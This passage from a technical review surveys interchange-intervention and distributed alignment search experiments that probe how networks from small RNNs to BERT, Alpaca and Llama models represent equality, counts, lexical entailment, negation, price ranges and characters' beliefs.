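A successful swap of "the left pair is equal" doesn't establish what the subspace contains. The subspace could encode whether the pair is equal, or it could encode the identities of the two objects, which later layers compare. Moving both identities to another input would also move their equality, so the two possibilities give the same IIA.

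To tell them apart, Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation for the left equality and trained a second one inside its subspace, looking for a part that held only the first object. If that part existed, swapping it would make the network compare the counterfactual's first object with the base's second. The IIA was 0.50 or 0.51 at every subspace size. The same test on a language model, covered in the next section, gave the opposite result.

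This supports the claim that the network uses an abstract relation that no longer depends on which objects stand in it. The evidence is not entirely independent of the main results, because DAS had already failed to find the first object anywhere in layer 1. That failure also applies only to linear subspaces that affect the output. Sutter and colleagues also got about 50% for the first object, even with non-linear featurizers, but their further experiments suggest that the hidden states still encode its identity and that the featurizers were too small to isolate it.

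### The control on untrained networks

DAS trains on the outputs it is supposed to predict, so it might create the behavior it appears to find. Geiger and colleagues checked this by running DAS on networks with random weights, which answer the equality task at chance. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the size of the hidden layers. In small networks, DAS could not raise IIA above chance. IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They attribute this to the greater amount of random structure to search.

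The control supports the results above, where the hidden layers were small, but it is weak evidence about networks of other sizes. Its result also depends on the featurizer. With a flexible non-linear one, Sutter and colleagues passed 80% on an untrained network with only 16 hidden units. A later section covers their proof of why this happens.

### Number variables in recurrent networks

Unlike equality, a count can take many values. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) looked for counts in networks trained to reproduce a quantity. The network reads between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and then a trigger token. It must then produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by an end token. Researchers had used a similar task with people whose language lacks number words. Training excluded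 the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17, and the analysis covers only networks that reached more than 99% accuracy.

One possible algorithm keeps a single count, which goes up during the demonstration and down during the response, and a phase variable that records which half of the task it is in. It stops when the count reaches zero. A second algorithm keeps two counts, one for each half, and stops when they match.

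Grant and colleagues tested these on GRUs and LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one token at a time and carry a fixed-size hidden state forward. They trained DAS on 10,000 swaps and scored it on held-out ones. A swap counted as a success only if the network got every remaining response token and the end token right, which is stricter than scoring a single true-or-false answer.

| Network | Response token | Featurizer | Single count | Phase | Demonstration count | Response count |
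|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | different | rotation | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| GRU | different | any invertible linear map | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GRU | same | rotation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| GRU | same | any invertible linear map | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LSTM | different | rotation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| LSTM | same | rotation | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

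When the response token differs from the demonstration tokens, the single-count algorithm clearly fits better. When the demonstration and response use the same token, neither algorithm aligns with GRUs. Their hidden states move along a line during the demonstration, jump to the start of a parallel line at the trigger, and then move in the same direction again at a speed that depends on the quantity.

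A more flexible featurizer restores the high scores. A rotation keeps its coordinates at right angles, so it can cleanly separate two variables only if the network also stores them at right angles. Suppose a two-unit network stored a count $c$ and a phase $p$ as

$$\mathbf{h} = c\,(1, 0) + p\,(0.6, 0.8).$$

Swapping the component along (1, 0) transfers the count, but also 0.6 of the difference in phase. A linear map with non-orthogonal axes can recover $c$ and $p$ exactly and swap either one alone.

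With the extra freedom, both algorithms score above 0.9, so IIA no longer distinguishes between them. This is partly because a linear map can build the single count by subtracting one of the two counts from the other. Grant and colleagues therefore conclude only that a linear map can recover distinct count and phase variables from the GRUs with a shared token and control the output through them, not that these GRUs have such variables. But such maps don't fit an algorithm equally well to every network. A third algorithm, designed to imitate the changing speed of the shared-token GRUs, scored 0.89 on one of them and 0.72 on a GRU with separate tokens.

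Looking at individual units was less reliable. In a 20-unit LSTM, two units closely followed the count, but swapping both gave an IIA of only 0.40, and the errors had no consistent pattern such as being off by one.

Even where a rotation works, the count isn't fully discrete. In a GRU with 128 units, swaps failed more often when the numbers were large and when the base and counterfactual counts were far apart. Small numbers are more common in training, which may partly explain the pattern. Wider GRUs also tended to have higher IIA, perhaps because their variables are more likely to lie at right angles to each other.

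### The same task in a transformer

Two-layer transformers solve the counting task without keeping a running count. Grant and colleagues got an IIA of only 0.11 to 0.13 for the single-count variable. When they replaced the whole current hidden vector after the first layer with one from another sequence, the networks' behavior matched the original 96% of the time.

The architecture explains why. A recurrent network carries its state forward, so it can add one to its count at each token. In a transformer, information moves between tokens only from one layer to the next, so adding to the previous token's count takes a new layer for every step, and two layers aren't enough to count to 20 this way.

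The transformer can instead look back at all the tokens at each step and add +1 for each demonstration token and −1 for each response token. Grant and colleagues tested this by swapping the value assigned to a single token, and got an IIA of 0.80. These transformers could partly rely on token positions instead of adding. Transformers trained on sequences with meaningless filler tokens, which make position a poor guide to quantity, had an IIA of 0.94. Recurrent networks and transformers with the same accuracy thus used different algorithms.

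### Onion representations

A linear map was enough to recover the counts in Grant and colleagues' recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small networks in which linear featurizers fail completely. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and repeat them in order. After a network reads the last token, its hidden state must contain the whole sequence. The causal variables are the tokens at each position.

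The researchers first guessed that each position has its own linear subspace. They tested this with a form of DAS that learns both a rotation and which coordinates belong to which position. If the base is (X, d, Y, c) and the counterfactual is (b, e, a, f), replacing the base's subspaces for positions 1 and 3 with those from the counterfactual should make the network output (b, d, a, c). They next guessed that the network stores pairs of neighboring tokens. The table gives the mean accuracy over five runs.

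| Hidden units | Task accuracy | Single tokens, linear | Token pairs, linear | Single tokens, by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Large networks fit the linear hypotheses, but the two smallest solve the task and fit neither. DAS might have missed subspaces that were there, so the researchers trained other GRUs of the same sizes that don't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. In these networks, the linear swap of token pairs worked 95% of the time at 64 units, so DAS can find subspaces in a vector that small when they exist. The check is less useful at 48 units because the modified network was worse at the task itself.

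The gates of the small GRUs, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state, suggested another explanation. They closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on, so later tokens entered at a smaller scale. A simplified model that Csordás and colleagues built shows how this can store a sequence. Each token has one direction, and its size falls by a factor of 0.4 at each position. The sequence (c, b, c) becomes

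$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{c} + 0.4\,\mathbf{b} + 0.16\,\mathbf{c} = 1.16\,\mathbf{c} + 0.4\,\mathbf{b}.$$

The largest component is c, so the network outputs c. It then receives c as its next input and subtracts one full c, which leaves 0.4b + 0.16c. Now b is the largest, so the network outputs b and removes it, which leaves only the final c. This is called an *onion representation* because the network peels off one layer at a time. No rotation can separate the first position from the third, because both copies of c lie along the same direction.

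The test of this idea on the real GRUs used a learned vector for each token and a learned scale for each position. Changing a token meant adding the difference between the new and old token vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position. The "by magnitude" column gives the results. At 64 units this worked 87% of the time, compared with 21% for a control without the learned change in scale.

The magnitude method also works on the largest networks, where single tokens have their own linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it can approximate the sharper gates of those networks closely enough to succeed. A high score alone would therefore not identify an onion representation. The evidence for one in the small GRUs also includes the failed linear swaps and the pattern of the gates. Csordás and colleagues expect that similar representations could arise in transformers, which also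 have to fit many features into a limited space, but did not test this.

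## Natural-language inference models

In natural-language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true. The usual labels are *entailment*, *contradiction* and *neutral*, where neutral means that the premise neither implies the hypothesis nor rules it out. Ordinary NLI examples require vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge, so nobody can write down an algorithm that solves them. Two artificial test sets avoid this problem because a known procedure generated their labels, and that procedure can serve as the high-level causal model.

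### MoNLI and its short program

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the MoNLI dataset in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They took sentences from SNLI, an existing NLI dataset, and replaced one noun in each with a more general or more specific one. Each pair of original and edited sentences gives two examples, one in each direction. For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", while the reverse is neutral. MoNLI has 2,678 examples. Exactly half of them are entailments, and 1,202 contain "not".

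A program of three steps gives the right label every time:

1. Find the lexical relation between the two nouns. It is *forward* if the premise has the more specific noun and *reverse* if it has the more general one.
2. If the sentences contain "not", switch the relation to its opposite.
3. Answer entailment for forward and neutral for reverse.

In the example, plants are more general than flowers, so the relation is reverse. The "not" switches it to forward, so the answer is entailment.

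The causal variable is the lexical relation from step 1. Suppose the base is the plants example and the counterfactual has the premise "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the hypothesis "A man is talking to someone in a car". The counterfactual's relation is forward. When it replaces the base's relation, the "not" in the base changes it to reverse, so the expected answer is neutral. The original answer to both inputs is entailment, so a swap that did nothing or only copied the counterfactual's answer would fail this test.

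### Whole-vector swaps in BERT

BERT trained only on SNLI scored 94.4% on the MoNLI examples without negation and 2.2% on those with it. The second score is close to the 0% that a model ignoring "not" would get. SNLI has only 38 examples with negation in both sentences, so BERT had little opportunity to learn how negation affects the answer. Adding a second dataset with about 18,000 such examples to the training data made almost no difference.

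Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on some of the negated examples and tested it on others, whose nouns it had never seen replaced in a negated sentence. Accuracy rose to 90.0%. Memorizing noun pairs would not be enough to achieve this, so the result suggests that BERT had learned something general about "not". They considered the evidence weak, though, because it concerned only BERT's behavior.

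The search for where BERT might store the lexical relation covered three tokens in each of the model's 12 layers: the two nouns and the classification token, a marker at the start of the input from which BERT produces its final label. Probes recovered the lexical relation from 34 of the resulting 36 vectors and the final answer from 32, so they hardly narrowed the search.

Trying every pair of examples at all 36 places would have taken close to 300 million swaps, so the researchers sampled swaps at all of them, picked the most promising place (the hypothesis noun at layer 3), and ran all 7 million swaps there. Each swap exchanged the whole vector. They linked two examples if swaps in both directions gave the predicted answers, then searched for groups in which every example was linked to every other. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together make up about 9% of MoNLI.

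If swaps had randomized the answers, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below 10⁻⁸. This baseline is easy to beat, because a swap that did nothing would also produce large groups by linking all the correctly answered examples that have the same lexical relation. Geiger and colleagues therefore required each group to contain both relations, so that some of its swaps must change the answer.

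The group of 98 contains only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI. They took this as a sign that the group covers a coherent region of meaning. But the vector may also carry something more specific than a relation that transfers only between examples about similar things. On the other hand, the real agreement may be higher than 9%. The search for groups was not exhaustive, BERT may store the relation in different places for different inputs, and a whole vector may be too large a unit to swap.

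### Sentences with several quantifiers

The program for the second test set, MQNLI (Multiply Quantified NLI), has a tree of intermediate variables, while MoNLI's has only one. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) built MQNLI in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* from a single sentence pattern of subject, verb and object. The subject and object each take one of four quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some", "no"), and adjectives, an adverb and a negation are optional. Two different nouns, verbs or modifiers always count as unrelated, so a model doesn't need to learn how their meanings relate, and all the difficulty lies in how the logical words combine.

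*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* gives an example with the premise "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and the hypothesis "some angry baker does not eat some bread". Earlier words take scope over later ones in MQNLI, so the hypothesis means that some angry baker eats no bread. The label follows from comparing matching phrases, starting with the smallest:

1. "Stale bread" entails "bread", and "happily eats" entails "eats".
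2. Therefore "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread".
3. The hypothesis negates its verb phrase, so the two verb phrases now exclude each other.
4. "Baker" is more general than "angry baker". If every baker does what the premise describes, no angry baker can do what the hypothesis describes, and the label is contradiction.

Each step produces one of seven relations, such as equivalence, entailment in either direction, or independence. Each intermediate result is a candidate causal variable.

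The tree defines more than 10²⁶ examples, so a model can see only a tiny fraction of them in training. Under the 2019 paper's definition, a test is fair only if the training data includes every combination of inputs that each step of the tree could receive. Given such data, a simple learner that memorizes a table for each step solves the task perfectly. Standard neural networks did not, and only networks designed to combine the two sentences phrase by phrase came close.

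BERT later reached about 90%. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether it did so by computing the relations in the tree. BERT matched parts of the tree, including relations between aligned phrases such as "stale bread" and "bread". A simpler baseline network showed no such structure. They also compared the interventions with probes, for the reason their three-digit toy network illustrates.

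The baseline is a useful control because it shows that swaps don't reveal the tree in every network trained on the task. It doesn't explain why BERT differs, since BERT was also pretrained and has a different architecture. *Inducing Causal Structure* aimed to repair the partial match, and hypothesized that BERT would solve MQNLI perfectly if trained to represent the phrase relations fully.

### A perfect score that split into words

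In 2023, Geiger and colleagues returned to MoNLI, using distributed alignment search to look for the lexical relation in a learned subspace instead of a whole vector. They started with a BERT model already trained on NLI and fine-tuned it until it answered every MoNLI example correctly, including held-out ones. They searched only the classification token's vector, partly because a rotation covering all tokens would have been too large.

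The table gives the IIA of three high-level causal models. The first has separate variables for negation and the lexical relation, the second has a variable only for the lexical relation, and the third stores the identity of one noun and computes everything else in the final step. Each cell lists the scores with 64, 128 and 256 coordinates per variable, in that order.

| Layer | Negation and lexical relation | Lexical relation only | Identity of one noun |
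|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.89 / 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.96 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.93 / 0.96 |
| 11 | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.88 |

At layer 9, with 256 coordinates for each variable, the full program scores 1.00. The nearest neuron-aligned match scores between 0.47 and 0.51 for all three models, which is close to chance. As in the equality experiment, these are the best of three runs on training data. The paper also lists a brute-force search over neurons for this task, but its nine scores are identical to the nine in the hierarchical equality table. Two different networks are unlikely to produce identical scores, so one row is probably a copy of the other, and the brute-force scores can't support a comparison here.

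A score of 1.00 could mean that BERT computes an abstract relation, forward or reverse, and stores it in the subspace. But as with the equality network, the subspace could just as well hold the two nouns, and their relation would move with them.

Swapping only part of the subspace can show whether it holds only the relation between the nouns or the nouns themselves. For example, a base without negation might have the premise noun "dog" and the hypothesis noun "pug", while the counterfactual has "organism" and "animal". Both pairs have the reverse relation, so if the subspace held only the relation, swapping any part of it would leave the answer neutral. If it holds the nouns, swapping only the hypothesis noun makes the network compare "dog" with "animal", and the answer becomes entailment.

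Geiger and colleagues ran this kind of test with the same nested search as on the equality network, looking for one noun inside the layer 9 subspace for the lexical relation. The IIA was 0.97 or 0.98, depending on the size of the subspace, compared with about 0.50 on hierarchical equality. They concluded that the apparent representation of entailment was a "data structure" made of two word identities.

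The direct search for a noun had supported the same conclusion, but less clearly. With 128 coordinates at layer 9, it scored 0.93, while the search inside the entailment subspace scored 0.98. Both searches could have reached the better solution, so the direct one must have stopped at a worse rotation.

The conclusion about two word identities goes slightly beyond what the test shows. Each swap moved only one noun (the premise noun according to the main text, the hypothesis noun according to the appendix). The test doesn't show that the other noun occupies the rest of the subspace, since later layers could get it from elsewhere in the network. The test also doesn't require full identities. One noun in a MoNLI pair is always a more general term for the other, so a network could store how general each noun is and compare the two values, and swapping one of those values would also pass the test.

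Either way, the subspace at layer 9 contains separable information about individual nouns, but it might not explicitly encode the relation between them. The decomposition test covered only that layer, so BERT may still compute an explicit relation later. The test also used a different fine-tuned model and a different token from the 2020 study, so it doesn't show what information the earlier whole-vector swaps moved.

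### Negation in off-the-shelf models

All these experiments used networks trained for the task. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) applied distributed alignment search to two general-purpose language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, without changing their weights. The models read one or three assumptions and a claim, then answer whether the claim is true, false or unknown. Given the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false and "John visited PlaceB" is unknown.

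In the hypothesized algorithm, the polarity of assumption $i$ is $p_i = +1$ if it is affirmative and $-1$ if it is negated, and $p_c$ is the same for the claim. The variable $m_i$ is 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The answer depends on

$$r = \sum_i m_i\,\rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = p_i\,p_c,$$

with true for $r=+1$, false for $-1$ and unknown for 0. At most one assumption matches the claim. The product $\rho_i$ is the *relative polarity*, which is positive when both sentences affirm the event or both deny it.

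Doan and colleagues designed controls to separate these variables. For example, a counterfactual that flips both polarities changes $p_c$ but not $\rho_i$. Swapping a subspace that holds the claim's polarity should then reverse a true or false answer, while swapping one that holds relative polarity should not change it. They tested on held-out events and reported the lowest IIA across the controls, not the average, so one failed control was enough to lower the score. The table gives the percentages for Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3-8B in that order, at the best layer for each position.

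| Variable | Last token of the claim | Answer position |
|---|---|---|
| Claim polarity | 77.0 / 88.1 | 52.4 / 13.3 |
| Assumption polarity | 68.3 / 70.2 | 41.7 / 15.3 |
| Matching event | 88.4 / 90.7 | 68.9 / 62.9 |
| Relative polarity | 99.8 / 99.9 | 99.4 / 99.3 |

Scores for the separate polarities fall by the answer position, as would be expected if the models had combined them by then. Relative polarity scores highest, but it is uncertain whether the subspace found for it actually encodes relative polarity, for a reason that resembles the MoNLI result. When the events match, positive relative polarity always means true and negative always means false. Doan and colleagues point out that a subspace holding only the answer would therefore score just as well.

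They looked for the difference by taking relative polarity from a counterfactual whose sentences described different events. When its value matched the base's, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. When the value was opposite, the answer flipped more than 99% of the time, as predicted. The swap was therefore flipping the answer almost regardless of the value, and a test using only opposite values would have looked like a success. The subspace had not been trained on such cases, so a more consistent subspace might still exist.

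The evidence that matching and relative polarity work together is better. Doan and colleagues started from a base with no matching event and replaced both variables using two separate counterfactuals. This produced the predicted true or false answer in 62.8% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model and the answer, compared with at most 12.5% when they replaced only one. But the relative polarity in these swaps also came from pairs about different events, so the swaps don't establish that the models multiply the two values as the formula does.

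The relative-polarity subspace was learned only from sentences with "did not", but it also worked for other negations, including "failed to", which contains no negation word. On 620 selected examples from MNLI, which has more natural text, swapping in the opposite value reversed the preference between true and false 84.6% of the time in Phi-4 Mini and 91.4% in Qwen3-8B.

The study's algorithm matches two events only if their subject, verb and object are identical. A taxi therefore never counts as a car, so the study doesn't revisit the question of word identities in MoNLI. The algorithm also fails on quantified subjects like those in MQNLI. Given "No one visited PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", it finds no matching event and returns "unknown", although the correct answer is "false".

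## Instruction-following models

Researchers trained most of the networks described so far on the task they then studied. In 2023, Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions but not trained specifically for their task. They knew of no earlier work that had applied causal abstraction to a large general-purpose language model.

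### Four ways to check a price

Each prompt gives a price range and then a price, and Alpaca must output "yes" if the price is in the range and "no" otherwise. For a range of \$1.30 to \$8.55, the correct output is "yes" for \$3.50 and "no" for \$9.50.

The experiment needed a task that has an intermediate step and that the model does well, which was hard to find in 2023. Wu and colleagues tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several open models, mostly without success. Even on the price task, Alpaca was right only 85% of the time, after they had excluded ranges narrower than \$2.50 or wider than \$7.50 because of its errors on them.

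They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary** has one variable, whether the price is above the lower limit. It checks the upper limit in the final step.
- **Both boundaries** has a variable for each limit and answers yes if the price passes both checks.
- **Midpoint distance** computes the midpoint of the range and answers yes if the price is no further from it than half the width of the range. The variable is the midpoint.
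- **Bracket identity** stores the two limits together and compares the price with them in the final step.

| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The best IIA is the highest score on held-out prompts at any layer and token, taken from the best of three training runs. The random-rotation scores differ because swaps change the expected answer less often under the last two algorithms. The boundary algorithms score 0.36 to 0.40 above the random-rotation baseline and the other two only 0.10 to 0.12 above it, so the gap between the two groups is larger than it is in the raw scores.

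IIA can exceed the task accuracy of 0.85 because it compares the output with the algorithm's answer, and a swap can correct an answer that Alpaca would otherwise have got wrong.

These scores aren't evidence for one boundary algorithm over the other. As with the equality network, a model that makes both checks separately also fits the algorithm with only one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the score for both boundaries is slightly lower because aligning two variables at once is harder.

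The search covered only tokens from the first digit of the price onward, and the range comes earlier in the prompt. The low scores for the other two algorithms therefore suggest only that none of the vectors tested carries the whole range in a form that a swap can transfer. Alpaca could still read the limits from the earlier tokens.

An intermediate score can also come from an algorithm that fits some inputs and not others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* gives an example from GPT-2-small, fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C". One alignment for the final answer scored about 0.78, but it worked mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. Wu and colleagues report averages, so we can't tell from them whether the midpoint or bracket algorithm also works mainly on certain inputs.

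### Where the boundary checks appear

The search covered seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, one token at a time. Scores for the boundary algorithms were high at layer 10 on token 75, just after the price. The scores dropped on tokens 76 to 79 and rose again in the upper layers of the last token. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca completes the boundary checks around token 75 and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces the answer. The pattern fits this account, but the researchers did not test the copying step directly.

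In the successful runs, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096. IIA stayed stable as the subspace shrank to this size.

That is still a lot of space for a true-or-false value, and the subspace may contain more than the result of the check. It can't contain only the price. In the training pair described earlier, the base has a range of \$2.50 to \$7.50 and the counterfactual has a price of \$9.50. Transferring that price would put it above the base's upper limit and make the answer no, but the algorithm predicts yes. A subspace containing the difference between the price and the lower limit, however, would pass the test. The nested search that found separate nouns in the MoNLI model might have settled this, but Wu and colleagues did not run one on Alpaca.

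### Moving the alignment to new prompts

Wu and colleagues next changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the algorithm. The correlation in the table measures how closely the pattern of IIA across layers and tokens matches the pattern in the main experiment.

| Test | Task accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed range, used for training | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| A different range, not used for training | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
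| Irrelevant sentence before the prompt | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Only prompts Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Only prompts Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For the first two rows, they trained the left-boundary alignment on the range \$5.49 to \$8.49 and tested it on \$2.51 to \$5.51. A subspace that recorded only whether the price was above \$5.49 would have passed in training but failed on the new range, where nearly every price that should get a yes is below \$5.49. The alignment did not fail there, so it tracks the price relative to the current limit.

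The irrelevant sentences, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap", also shifted the rest of the prompt to later positions, and the alignment still worked. In the True/False test, the pattern changed most in the top layers of the last token, and excluding those layers raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. This makes sense if the checks don't depend on the output words until Alpaca is about to produce them.

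The IIA of 0.71 on wrong answers is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears, because zero is the wrong baseline. Wu and colleagues note that 0.71 is far above the task accuracy of zero and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the right answer. As with the AND network, however, a swap that does nothing can still match the algorithm's prediction. With two possible answers, chance IIA is closer to one half.

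### Why the transfer tests matter

One control tests how much of the score might come from the search itself by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. For the algorithm with both boundaries, IIA at layer 10 and token 75 was 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with the random one, so swapping arbitrary directions is not enough to produce the higher score. But the learned rotation was trained on 20,000 examples and the random one was not trained at all, so this control can't show whether training found a variable that Alpaca uses or created an effect of its own.

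The second control ran the same search on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which can't do the task. IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, and always giving the most common answer would score 66%. The search had mostly found directions that push the output toward "yes" or "no" without distinguishing the two cases. It could also find directions that push it toward "dog" and "give". IIA fell to 0% on all the transfer tests and on a second network with different random weights.

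Changing the wording or price range of the prompts can separate a variable that Alpaca uses to compare prices from an accident of the search. Testing on more prompts of the same kind can't, because an accident that depends on the wording will work on those prompts too. After a change, a real variable should still work, while an effect that depends on details of the training prompts should disappear. Alpaca's alignment kept nearly all of its accuracy under three such changes, and the random network's alignment failed under all of them.

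The 0% figure somewhat exaggerates this contrast. Always answering yes or always answering no would usually score well above zero, so the outputs after the swap must have lacked the required words. Alpaca produces those words without any intervention, so even a useless alignment would score around 50%, which is the fair baseline for Alpaca's 83% to 95%. The transfer tests also all check whether a price lies between two limits, so they don't show that Alpaca uses the same variables for other comparisons.

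### Tracking what a character believes

More capable open models let researchers study harder tasks. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The instructions say that characters know only what they did or saw. Bob therefore believes that the bottle contains beer, and when the model is asked what he believes the cup contains, the correct answer is "unknown".

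The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of these questions correctly, and 92% when the story also described who could see whom. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 72% and 31%.

The causal variables are *ordering IDs*, which record whether a character, container or drink is the first or second of its kind in the story. The hypothesized algorithm has four steps:

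1. Give each character, container and drink an ordering ID.
2. At each drink's token, store the IDs of its character and container together with the drink's own ID.
3. At the question, take the IDs of the character and container in question, find the drink stored with the same two IDs, and retrieve that drink's ID.
4. Use the drink's ID to find its token, and retrieve the word.

Prakash and colleagues call the last two steps *lookbacks*. These steps rely on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Attention compares the current token's query vector with each earlier token's key vector and brings forward information from the tokens whose keys match best. In a lookback, the ID in the query serves as a pointer and its copy in the key serves as an address.

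To test step 4, the experimenters used a base prompt whose answer is "coffee", the second drink in the story. The counterfactual prompt has the same question, but its story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. The experimenters exchanged the vector at the final token, which is the same in both prompts.

When they did this after layer 56, the output was "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector there already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the output was "beer", which is not the answer to either prompt. The vector must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the base story.

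They tested the source of the IDs in a similar way. Swapping the vectors for the characters and containers mostly had no effect on its own, as the algorithm predicts, because the pointer and the address change together and still match. When they also held the vectors at the drinks' tokens fixed, only the pointer changed, and between layers 20 and 34 the model answered with the other drink.

If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model has to update Bob's beliefs. Replacing the vectors for that sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the correct drink between layers 10 and 23, and replacing the vectors for the question had the same effect after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but replacing both together worked throughout. Prakash and colleagues infer a third lookback, whose pointer and address no longer match if only one of them changes.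 They are less sure what it retrieves, but their evidence suggests that it is the observed character's ordering ID.

The researchers found similar results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, although they swapped only whole vectors in these models. On BigToM, an existing set of belief questions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed the same sequence of steps at similar layers, so the algorithm may carry over to new stories. Unlike Alpaca's alignment, the learned subspaces did not carry over.

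### A belief, or any stored value?

The lookback algorithm describes how a model finds the right drink, but it leaves open whether the model marks a value as a belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tests this with DAS on prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Most of the experiments used 7-billion-parameter base models, which have no instruction tuning, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families.

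The researchers first learned a subspace that controls the color Anna believes in. The same subspace then changed the answer about reality 89% to 95% as effectively. Someone who tested only questions about Anna could have called it a belief variable, but the transfer test showed that this name is too narrow, since the subspace seems to hold a color whether or not anyone believes it. The transfer test on Alpaca, by contrast, supported the name that the researchers had given the variable.

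A second kind of subspace, at the question, selects which color to report. Suppose the base question is about what Anna thinks, and the counterfactual question is about reality in a story with different colors. Swapping in the counterfactual's value for this subspace makes the model report the real color from the base story, without bringing over any color from the counterfactual. Steele and colleagues call this subspace a *router* and found separate routers for belief and reality.

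Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs stated in the prompt with beliefs the model must infer from what a character saw. In the base models, a subspace learned on one kind of belief controlled the other at 74% to 97% of its full effect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figure was 89% from inferred to stated beliefs but only 47% in the other direction. A result from a base model may therefore not hold fully after instruction tuning. All the stories come from a few templates, which they list as a limitation.

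### Retrieving names from longer lists

With only two characters, every item is either first or last. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used up to 20 groups of related items. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

A model could find an item in three ways. A *positional* mechanism stores the number of the group, a *lexical* mechanism stores the name in the question, and a *reflexive* mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself. The following pair of inputs separates them:

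- **Base:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Counterfactual:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The experimenters replace the whole vector at the last token, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

| What the vector carries | Value from the counterfactual | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
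| Position | second group | jam |
| Name in the question | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| Nothing relevant | none | tea |

In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, position controlled the output almost completely for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of outputs in the middle. Many of the other outputs came from groups near the predicted one, as if the model encoded position only approximately. This is consistent with the ordering IDs in the belief stories, since two-item stories have only a first and a last position, where this mechanism works best.

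In the middle of the list, the other mechanisms matter more, and the order of words within a group determines which one dominates. When the answer comes last in its group, the model mostly uses the name in the question. It can't do this when the answer comes first, as in "Who loves tea?", because tokens can't attend to later ones. The vector at "Tim" can't contain information about the later word "tea", so the model has to use a pointer to "Tim".

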